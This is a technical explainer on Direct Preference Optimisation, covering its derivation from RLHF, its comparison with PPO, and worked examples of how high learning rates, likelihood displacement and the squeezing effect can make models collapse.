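# Direct Preference Optimisation and its collapse at high learning rates

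## How DPO works and how it differs from reinforcement learning on preferences

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI used for ChatGPT. RLHF trains a separate model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, without a scoring model. Developers typically apply DPO late in training, for example to make a model more helpful or more likely to decline dangerous requests.

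If each DPO training step changes the model too much, the model may end up writing incoherent text, failing at tasks it could do before, or complying with requests it previously declined.

### The model, the data and the learning rate

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x, which is called a *policy* in reinforcement learning and written π. Long responses have tiny probabilities, so researchers work with logarithms. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a log-probability of about −69.

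Before preference training, a model usually goes through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which it learns to imitate given responses. Preference training then starts from the SFT model and uses a frozen copy of it, the *reference model*, as a baseline for measuring change.

Preference data consist of a prompt and two responses, one *chosen* (judged better) and one *rejected*. These judgements are noisy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The data are *on-policy* if the responses are sampled from the model being trained, and *off-policy* if they come from elsewhere, such as another model or an old dataset. Pairs sampled from the SFT model are on-policy at the first step and become less so as training moves the policy away from that model.

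Training changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. At each step the computer calculates the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters would lower the training loss fastest, and moves the parameters that way. The *learning rate* sets how far they move. Researchers write it in scientific notation, so 1e-6 means 0.000001. Some runs use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices instead.

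The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. *Over-refusal* means declining harmless requests. A model that declines every request has a refusal rate of 100% but is useless, because it declines the harmless ones too. *Collapse* is a sudden, large loss of a measured ability or of coherent output.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Ouyang and colleagues gave the best-known account of RLHF in their work on InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. They began with SFT on about 13,000 prompts, using demonstrations written largely by hired labellers. Next, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the resulting comparisons. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 further prompts to train the SFT model to produce answers that the reward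 model scored more highly.

The reward model turns comparisons into numbers with the help of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Suppose each response has a hidden reward r(x, y). The probability that a person will judge response y₁ better than y₂ then depends only on the difference between their rewards:

p(y₁ better than y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the data, where y_w is the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the probability unchanged, and the derivation of DPO uses this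 fact.

Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference model:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average is over prompts and over the policy's responses to them. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from π. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If the reference model splits its probability equally between two responses and the policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37. The constant β (beta) controls how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the reference model, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02.

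The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to those of the SFT model, because the reward model learned from similar responses and scores very different text less reliably. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety in the output, since without it the policy may produce only a few high-scoring answers.

The usual algorithm for the last stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed it on simulated robots and Atari games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and another model, called the critic or value function, estimates the expected score. PPO combines the scores and estimates into an *advantage* A for each token, which is positive where the result was better than expected and negative where it was worse. The update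 then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with negative advantage.

Repeated updates on one batch can carry the policy much too far. Schulman and colleagues therefore compute the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the batch, and maximise

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

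The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε commonly 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, raising the ratio above 1.2 does not increase the objective further, so the gradient for that token becomes zero. If the ratio has moved the wrong way, say to 0.5, the gradient remains and pushes it back up. On seven simulated robot tasks, where a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, training with this clip averaged 0.82. Training without a clip or a KL penalty averaged −0.39, mainly because the policy scored far below the random starting policy on one task. Training with fixed KL penalties averaged between 0.62 and 0.72. These were small networks controlling robots, and the scores do not carry over to language models, but they show how badly unrestrained updates can damage a policy.

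Clipping does not strictly limit how far the policy can move. Every ratio equals 1 at the start of each round, so the clip has no effect on the first update, and one very large step can take a ratio well past 1.2 before the clip applies. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch of 512 responses into eight parts and updated the policy once on each part, so the clip could act on seven updates per round. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, a zone around the old policy where updates are considered safe.

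### From the reward objective to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues started from the same objective, reward minus β times the KL divergence, and asked which policy maximises it for a given reward function. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y) / β

over responses from π. The reward term can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies the reference probability by exp(r / β). The products no longer sum to one, so they need a normalising constant Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all possible responses. This gives a new distribution:

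π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π_r, the reference model with each response reweighted according to its reward.

In this formula, a larger β keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model. If the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1, but only about 1.2 times as likely at β = 0.5.

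Nobody can compute π_r directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. The step that makes DPO work is to solve the formula for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β · log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term β · log Z(x), so subtraction removes it. What remains is an expression for human preferences in terms of two language models, with no reward model and no intractable sum. Replacing the unknown optimal policy with the policy π in training, and maximising the probability of the recorded preferences, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

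loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

Each of the two terms inside σ is an *implicit reward*, which is β times the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of a response to the reference model's. The *preference margin* is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. The loss has the same form as the loss for training a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score. That is why the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens DPO to supervised learning.

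### One preference pair in numbers

The loss needs four log-probabilities per pair, for two responses under two models. Suppose that some way into training with β = 0.1 they have these values:

| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −38 | −41 | −3 | −0.3 |

The margin is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5. The logistic function converts this to an implied probability of σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62 that a person would judge the chosen response better. The loss is −log σ(0.5) ≈ 0.47. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.69.

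A gradient step on this pair raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by β · σ(−margin). The factor σ(−margin) is 0.5 at the start and about 0.38 at a margin of 0.5, and it shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly therefore get the largest weights. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because a version without it could make the language model degenerate.

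With a smaller β, the policy must change more to reach the same margin. For a margin of 2, which implies a preference of 88%, the two log-ratios must differ by 20 at β = 0.1 but by only 4 at β = 0.5. A difference of 20 means that the ratios themselves differ by a factor of almost 500 million.

The margin depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. If the policy's log-probabilities were −47 for the chosen response and −48 for the rejected one, the log-ratios would be −5 and −10, the margin would again be 0.5, and the loss would not change. But the chosen response would now be about 150 times less likely than under the reference model. A fall in the probability of the chosen response while the margin grows is called *likelihood displacement*.

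### What limits change in each method

PPO and DPO both use a reference model and a constant β, but they differ in which responses enter the calculation.

PPO trains on text that the current policy has just written. If an update makes the policy produce nonsense, the next batch will contain nonsense. The reward model can then give it a low score, and the log-ratio to the reference model shows how far the policy has moved. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, point out that this sampling is necessary, because the RLHF objective uses the *reverse* KL divergence, which is an average over the policy's own responses and so has to be estimated from samples of them. The *forward* KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it can be computed from fixed data from that model. As *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*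 (2025) explains, reverse KL penalises a policy for giving high probability to text that the reference model finds unlikely, while forward KL penalises it for neglecting text that the reference model finds likely.

Standard DPO generates no text during training. It trains on a fixed set of preference pairs and uses the reference model only to compute the log-ratios of the responses in those pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang et al., 2025) describes the KL constraint in DPO as implicit, which is accurate provided that "implicit" isn't taken to mean that DPO measures the divergence during training.

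The DPO loss can fall even as the policy shifts most of its probability to an incoherent response. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the reference model gives the chosen one a probability of 50%, the rejected one 49%, and an incoherent one that appears nowhere in the training data 1%. If the policy moves from these probabilities to 5%, 0.1% and 94.9%, then at β = 0.1 the DPO margin rises to about 0.39 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, so the policy has improved by DPO's measure. Meanwhile, the reverse KL rises from zero to about 4.2. PPO would draw the incoherent response in roughly 19 out of 20 samples, and both the reward model and the KL penalty would count against it. Whether DPO training actually moves a model in this direction depends on the gradient, the data and the size of the steps.

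Song and colleagues analysed this gap in terms of *coverage*, the extent to which the data include the responses that a policy might produce. They proved that DPO is guaranteed to converge to the best policy only under global coverage, which requires every policy under consideration to give every response a probability within a fixed multiple of the reference model's. For RLHF with fresh samples, it is enough that this holds for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. Without global coverage, the policy that minimises the DPO loss can have an infinite reverse KL divergence from the reference model. A real language model gives every text some positive probability, so in practice the divergence stays finite, though it can be very large. The RLHF guarantee applies only to a policy that optimises the objective well, so it does not cover a run with oversized steps.

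Two proposed fixes support this diagnosis. Song and colleagues' method, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on fixed pairs and adds a reverse KL penalty estimated from fresh, unlabelled responses. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) adds the same kind of penalty but learns from the pairs in a different way. Both methods restore the KL measurement that DPO's derivation made it possible to omit.

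| | RLHF with PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in training | Fresh samples from the current policy | A fixed set of pairs |
| Source of the training signal | Reward model's scores | Recorded preferences |
| Limit on a single update | Clipped probability ratios | None in the loss |
| Limit on total change | Penalty on measured KL, in the usual set-up | Log-ratios on the responses in the data |
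| Models involved | Policy, reference model, reward model, critic | Policy and reference model |

The learning rate appears in neither objective. In the derivation, β determines where the best policy lies, but the derivation doesn't describe the path training takes to reach it. PPO's clipping and fresh samples partly constrain that path. In DPO, the learning rate and other optimiser settings control the size of each step. PPO runs can fail too, and a later section compares how often and under what conditions each method fails.

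### When the two objectives share an optimum

Rafailov and colleagues stated that DPO "implicitly optimizes the same objective" as RLHF. The derivation supports this claim when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reference model gives every response a positive probability, the policy is flexible enough to represent the optimal distribution π_r, and the data are rich enough to identify it. Even then, the two methods share an optimum but don't necessarily follow the same path to it during training.

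Theorists have most closely examined the condition that the model be flexible enough to express the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) treats DPO as a projection, which finds the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those the model can express. DPO recovers the RLHF policy if the model can express the true reward. Otherwise, the result depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data, and the trained policy may earn a lower average reward than the model it started from. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) similarly concludes that when the policy class cannot represent the optimum, RLHF still finds the best policy within the class, while DPO may not. Both results assume ideal optimisation, so the difference they describe does not come from the choice of learning rate.

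Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim, in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, that the equivalence fails whenever the reference model favours the rejected response too strongly. In the table of log-probabilities, for example, the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 4 higher than the chosen one. If training had moved the policy only to −41 for the chosen response and −39.5 for the rejected one, the loss would already have dropped to 0.58, but the rejected response would still be more likely. The objection is sound as a warning that a falling DPO loss does not guarantee a policy that favours the chosen response.

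It is less convincing as a refutation of the derivation, because the identity between rewards and log-ratios holds whichever response is more likely. Yang and colleagues themselves note that the optimal RLHF policy also favours the rejected response in such cases. At β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum would favour the chosen response in this pair only if the true reward difference were above 0.4, which is equivalent to about 60% of people judging the chosen response better.

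### Why developers adopted DPO

DPO appealed to developers in 2023 because it replaced the reward model, the sampling and the reinforcement learning loop with a single loss that can be written in a few lines of code. Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as complex and often unstable, and presented DPO as stable and needing almost no tuning.

Their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, gave some support to both points. In one test, GPT-2-large learned to continue film reviews with positive sentiment, and a classifier supplied the true reward. DPO earned a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence from the reference model. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

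The film-review result shows that a DPO policy can stay close to its reference model even though the loss never measures the divergence between them. However, the conditions were favourable because the pairs came from the SFT model itself, with six comparisons for each of 25,000 prompts, so the data covered the model's likely output well. The 22 runs in that comparison varied the constants that control how conservative each method is, with β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. They did not vary the learning rate, which was 1e-6 by default, so the comparison does not test whether DPO is stable at higher rates.

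## Theory: why large updates can damage a model trained with DPO

DPO has no equivalent of PPO's clipping, so the size of each parameter update depends on the gradient of the DPO loss and on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates.

### The gradient and its weight

For one preference pair with preference margin m, the gradient of the DPO loss is

∇ loss = −β · σ(−m) · [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ]

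Training moves the parameters opposite to the gradient, so their direction depends on the bracket, which involves only the two responses in the pair. The reference model affects the update only through m, so for any single pair it can weaken the update but never reverse it.

The weight σ(−m) shrinks only as the margin grows, and β determines how far the policy must move before that happens:

| Gap between log-ratios | σ(−m) at β = 0.01 | σ(−m) at β = 0.1 | σ(−m) at β = 0.5 |
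|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| 50 | 0.38 | 0.007 | practically 0 |

At the common setting of β = 0.1, a gap of 20 still leaves a weight of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of its starting value, even though the relative odds of the two responses have changed enormously. The weight therefore shrinks updates substantially only once the gap is large, and it depends only on the margin for that pair. A policy that has become incoherent on everything else can still have a small margin on the pair, and so a large weight.

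### How Adam turns the learning rate into distance

Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η and moves the parameters by the result, so a small gradient gives a small step. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW instead. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average M of recent gradients and a running average V of their squares, and changes the parameter by

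η · M / ( √V + ε )

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient becomes ten times larger, M and √V both become ten times larger and the step stays the same. The factor β in front of the DPO gradient therefore has little effect on step size, although β still matters inside σ(−m). Adam also offsets a shrinking weight. If the margins of all pairs grow together and their weights fall from 0.5 to 0.12, the steps return to about their former size once the running averages catch up.

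This rescaling preserves the relative weights of different pairs and the consistency of the gradient's sign. A parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign moves by about η at every step, while one whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves. Over 1,000 steps in a consistent direction, a parameter moves by about 0.001 at a constant learning rate of 1e-6 and by about 0.05 at 5e-5, almost regardless of β. The cancellation fails when gradients are so small that ε dominates the denominator, which a later section covers.

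### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a policy can give only three responses to a prompt and has only two parameters. Each response has two features, and its score is the first feature times the first parameter plus the second feature times the second parameter. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Let the parameters start at (1.504, 0):

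| Response | Features | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (1, 0.1) | 1.504 | 0.45 |
| Rejected | (1, −0.1) | 1.504 | 0.45 |
| Other | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.10 |

The first feature might represent answering the question and the second an effusive tone. The chosen and rejected responses both answer the question, and the chosen one is slightly warmer. The third response is effusive but nonsensical.

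In the DPO gradient, the softmax total is the same for both responses and cancels out. The direction of the update is simply the difference between their features, (1, 0.1) − (1, −0.1) = (0, 0.2). What the two responses share, answering the question, has disappeared. The table shows what happens as training adds multiples of (0, 0.2) to the parameters, with the starting policy as the reference model and β = 0.1:

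| Units moved along (0, 0.2) | Chosen | Rejected | Other | Chosen ÷ rejected | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.449 | 0.431 | 0.119 | 1.04 | 0.691 |
| 5 | 0.423 | 0.346 | 0.231 | 1.22 | 0.683 |
| 10 | 0.332 | 0.222 | 0.446 | 1.49 | 0.673 |
| 20 | 0.104 | 0.047 | 0.849 | 2.23 | 0.654 |

After 1 unit the policy has barely changed. After 20 units it gives the nonsense response 85% of the time, even though the loss has fallen at every stage and the chosen response is more than twice as likely as the rejected one. The weight σ(−m) has dropped only from 0.50 to 0.48, so it has barely reduced the gradient.

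A single step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 400 covers the 20 units, and so do about 408 steps with a learning rate of 1. Both end in the same place because the direction (0, 0.2) never changes. The damage in this example comes from the distance moved, so dividing that distance into smaller steps does not help.

The fall in the chosen response's probability is called likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025) named it in *Unintentional Unalignment* and tested whether it can undo a model's refusals, which a later section describes. Displacement is not always harmful, because its effect depends on which responses gain probability. If a 100-token response loses 5 units of log-probability, its tokens have become about 5% less likely on average, and the lost probability may have gone to good paraphrases.

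The example also suggests that pairs of nearly identical responses carry the most risk, because the features they share cancel and the policy has to change a lot to separate them. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) describes a pair in which both responses were good, with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard loss treats one response as the winner and the other as the loser, however close their rewards are. After training, the model's answers to that prompt became verbose and earned low rewards.

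### What a high learning rate adds in a real network

Developers usually fix the number of passes through the data and then choose a learning rate. A higher rate therefore moves the model further for each preference pair, and the example shows why this alone can damage it. The example leaves out two effects that occur in a real network.

One way large updates can damage a model is by overshooting a minimum of the loss. Near a minimum, the loss is shaped like a valley, and its curvature λ measures how steeply the sides rise. Each step of gradient descent multiplies a parameter's signed distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. If λ is 10, a learning rate of 0.19 gives a factor of −0.9, so the parameter jumps from side to side but settles. After 50 steps, its distance from the bottom is less than 1% of what it was at the start. A learning rate of 0.21 gives a factor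 of −1.1, and after 50 steps the parameter is more than 100 times further away than it was at the start. In this example, a small increase in the learning rate makes the parameter diverge instead of converge, and many small steps do not end in the same place as a few large ones.

Although the loss on a single DPO pair keeps falling as the margin grows, the loss over a dataset of many pairs has a minimum that a large step can overshoot, because the pairs share parameters and noisy human judgements make them conflict. A deep network's log-probabilities also change nonlinearly with its parameters, so the gradient can poorly predict the effect of a large step. Adam changes the limit on the learning rate by rescaling each parameter's update, but does not remove it.

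The other effect is on prompts outside the current training pair. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derived a formula for how one update on a prompt x_u changes the model's predictions for another prompt x_o:

Δ log π(y | x_o) = −η · A · K · G + O(η²)

G is the *residual*, the gap between the model's current predictions on the training example and the training target. K measures how similarly the network processes the two inputs, and A converts changes in raw scores into changes in log-probability. Ren and Sutherland illustrated the formula with handwritten digits. Training a small network on a 4 raises the probability it gives to "4" for other 4s and for digits that look similar, such as 9s. In DPO, the chosen and rejected responses each contribute a residual, with the same weight β · σ(−m) but opposite signs.

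Every side effect in the first term grows in proportion to the learning rate. A preference dataset about politeness may contain no arithmetic, so nothing in the loss corrects a side effect on arithmetic. The last term, O(η²), is an error term, and its bound quadruples when the learning rate doubles. The formula is therefore reliable for small steps but of little use for the large ones most likely to cause collapse. It also assumes that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland checked this assumption in their experiments, but a very large update could break it.

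### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland used the same framework to explain why the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected response often fall during DPO training. In their experiments, every similar response they tracked also became less likely. Because probabilities must sum to one, some other response must have become more likely.

Their answer was the *squeezing effect*. Pushing down one option in a softmax moves probability mainly to whichever other option was already most likely. Suppose a model has four possible next tokens, and training can adjust the raw score, or *logit*, of each one freely. The table shows the result of one gradient step of size 1 that pushes down only token D, which is unlikely, and of a separate step that pushes down only token A, which is likely:

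| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.803 | 0.595 |
| B | 0.200 | 0.139 | 0.280 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.113 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by only 0.008, yet A gains 0.103, mostly from B and C. The gradient raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, so A's logit rises most. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of all three other tokens.

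Ren and Sutherland proved two parts of this pattern for a simple classifier: the rejected option always loses probability, and the most likely other option always gains. They also described trends that are not guaranteed to hold. Likely options tend to gain at the expense of unlikely ones, and the squeeze tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated or the rejected option is already very unlikely. In a language model, repeated squeezing could leave a few tokens with nearly all the probability, which would explain why some models repeat the same phrases after DPO.

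The effect should therefore be strongest with off-policy data, because another model's responses are often unlikely under the policy. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tested this by making the rejected responses more likely before DPO began. The probabilities of other responses then fell more slowly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability. Their loss is small, but the weight σ(−m) often does not shrink their gradient enough.

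DPO also pushes the chosen response up, so squeezing is only part of its effect. In the four-token example, if B is chosen and D rejected, the two pushes on A and C cancel exactly. B then rises from 0.20 to about 0.41 and A falls to 0.52. In longer responses, this cancellation breaks down once the chosen and rejected responses diverge. The model then predicts each response's next token from different preceding text, and only the downward push acts on predictions that follow the rejected text. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the effect becomes more complicated when both pushes act on whole sequences.

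The downward push may also be useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) measured the two halves of the DPO gradient separately. On material outside the training distribution, the push from rejected responses at first worked against the push from chosen ones, but later in training it made its own contribution. The paper suggests that this may help explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning, so removing the downward push altogether could harm generalisation.

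On its own, squeezing predicts drift. If ten steps of size 0.1 replace the single step against token D, A ends at 0.815 instead of 0.803, so the size of the steps hardly matters. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, describe how the drift can gather speed. They treat the push against a rejected response as gradient descent with a negative learning rate. To a first approximation, each step multiplies the residual along a direction of curvature λ by

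1 + |η| · μ · λ

where μ is the squared length of the example's feature vector. Because this factor is above 1, the residual grows, and it grows fastest where the curvature is greatest. In a three-class simulation, Luo and colleagues first trained a classifier on class 0, then pushed down class 1. The probabilities of classes 1 and 2 both fell while that of class 0 rose, as the squeezing effect predicts.

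This growth is slow at first and fast later, so a run could appear healthy for some time before it deteriorates. The growth still depends mainly on the total distance. One hundred steps at a growth rate of 1% multiply the residual by 2.7, and ten steps at 10% multiply it by 2.6. The growth is also limited, because a residual is a difference between probabilities and cannot exceed 1 for any option. The formula has an error of order η², so we cannot use it to determine what happens when one step is very large.

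### The three properties and the question of exploding gradients

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) offers a different account, based on how the loss changes with the probability of each whole response. The title refers to three tendencies: the probability of the rejected response drops drastically, training degrades into suppressing rejected responses instead of promoting chosen ones, and probability disperses to responses that are not in the data.

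Their argument starts from a ratio. With π⁺ for the probability of the chosen response and π⁻ for that of the rejected one,

(∂loss / ∂π⁻) ÷ (∂loss / ∂π⁺) = −π⁺ / π⁻

If the chosen response is 1,000 times as likely as the rejected one, the loss is 1,000 times as sensitive to a small change in the rejected response's probability (π⁻) as to the same change in the chosen response's probability (π⁺). For β below 1, as π⁻ approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to π⁻ goes to infinity and the derivative with respect to π⁺ goes to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that training loses control of the chosen response's probability. That probability then tends to fall along with the rejected response's, because the two responses share many tokens.

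Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, reach a similar result. They write the derivative for the rejected response as β · σ(−m) / π⁻ and warn that this makes updates unbounded as π⁻ approaches zero.

These infinities largely do not reach the parameters, so they are not a good explanation for sudden collapse. Training changes a token's probability p through its logit, and the derivative of p with respect to that logit is p(1 − p). When p is tiny, this factor is also tiny and cancels the large 1/p. Yan and colleagues do this calculation in an appendix and find that the token-level gradients for chosen and rejected responses are on the same scale. They concede that DPO may not cause numerical instability in generating a single token, but maintain that the three properties still matter over a whole sequence.

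DPO's token-level gradients share a common factor, which shrinks as (π⁻)^β once the margin is large, where π⁻ is the probability of the rejected response. At β = 0.1, this factor falls only fourfold when π⁻ falls by a factor of a million. This is the slow decay of σ(−m) in a different form. The push against a rejected response stays bounded, but it continues long after the response's probability has become negligible.

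Yan and colleagues' comparison with reward models has a similar weakness. They show that the loss for training a reward model has balanced gradients with respect to the rewards of the two responses, but the DPO loss also has balanced gradients with respect to its implicit rewards. The difference is that training a reward model can lower one response's score without changing any model's response probabilities. DPO's implicit rewards are tied to probabilities that sum to one, so every change to them shifts probability between responses.

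In a toy model by Yan and colleagues, DPO shifted probability towards responses that never appeared in the preference data. A small neural network assigned probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four of the responses were chosen, four were rejected, and two were absent from the data. Every chosen and rejected response started at 0.12, to represent on-policy data. Over 2,000 passes through the data, the chosen responses first became more likely and then less so, while the unseen responses gained. The best response peaked at about 0.6. The effect was mildest when both chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12 instead of 0.02.

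This improvement followed by decline looks like gradual over-training. The toy model also repeats the same few pairs far more often than ordinary DPO does. Yan and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that individual tokens recur many times in real data.

They then trained two Baichuan2 language models, with 13 billion and 33 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. GPT-4 graded the solutions, and the table gives the average share that earned full marks on two test sets:

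| Source of the training pairs | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Both responses on-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Chosen off-policy, rejected on-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Chosen on-policy, rejected off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Both responses off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

On-policy pairs gave the best result for both models, and the log-probability of rejected responses fell most slowly with these pairs. The 13B results also fit the squeezing effect, since both conditions with off-policy rejected responses scored below the untrained model. The 33B results fit less well, because training on wholly off-policy pairs improved that model by about 2 percentage points. The "on-policy" responses for the 13B model came from the 33B model, which Yan and colleagues considered similar enough.

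Yan and colleagues compared DPO with PPO by training the 33B model to write Chinese poems and advertising slogans with fixed formal requirements. PPO scored higher on six of seven measures, including the tone pattern of poems (0.82 against 0.75) and their titles (1.00 against 0.78). DPO scored slightly higher on the number of lines. DPO still improved on the starting model on all seven measures, so it did not collapse in these runs. Yan and colleagues attribute PPO's advantage largely to its avoiding the three properties, but the experiment does not separate that effect from those of the reward model, the fresh samples or the clipping.

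They also don't test the learning rate. They call β the most sensitive setting and the learning rate less significant, but report no sweep of either for the standard loss. In their appendix, they mention learning rates of both 5e-7 and 5e-6, and describe the second as part of the best combination they had found.

### Can the loss fall while the chosen response disappears?

Cho and colleagues' more durable argument is that the DPO loss goes to zero as the probability of the rejected response goes to zero, whatever positive probability the chosen response has. In their example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With β = 0.1, a policy that raises the chosen response to 0.9 and leaves the rejected one at 0.1 has a loss of 0.65. A policy that cuts the chosen response to 0.004 and the rejected one to one in ten billion has a loss of only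 0.18, even though it gives more than 99% of its probability to responses that are neither chosen nor rejected in the data.

In this illustration, the log-probability of the chosen response can rise only slightly, because a probability cannot exceed 1, while that of the rejected response can fall without limit. A real response with a log-probability of −42 has much more room to rise, so the imbalance is less severe. The argument also shows only that the loss permits such a policy, not that training reaches it.

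Cho and colleagues looked for this behaviour in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They trained it for 100 epochs on 1% of a preference dataset, with a learning rate of 5e-5 and β = 0.1. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell, the rejected ones more steeply, and the combined probability of the two gradually declined. At the end of training, the KL divergence from the reference model was 372. When asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the model kept repeating the same unsimplified line of algebra.

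This is an example of incoherent output after DPO at a high learning rate, but the experiment was not designed to test the learning rate. In their main experiment, Cho and colleagues used rates of 5e-7 and 1e-6 for three passes over the full dataset of about 64,000 pairs, and DPO raised the model's score on an instruction-following test from 23.0 to 25.3. The run that ended in repetition processed about a third as many pairs, at a rate 50 to 100 times higher. As a rough estimate, multiplying learning rate by pairs processed, its weights could move 17 to 33 times as far. It also saw each pair 100 times instead of three, so memorisation may have contributed. Cho and colleagues also remark that real language models tend to stay close to the reference model even at high learning rates and over many passes, which is hard to reconcile with a divergence of 372.

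The reported decline in this run was gradual. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the chosen response's probability as falling late in training.

### How gradual drift can look like sudden collapse

Overshoot is the only argument above that gives a threshold for the learning rate, with training stable just below it and unstable just above. In the worked example, the squeezing effect, the three properties and the shape of the loss, probabilities change smoothly with distance, though measured behaviour can still change abruptly as a result.

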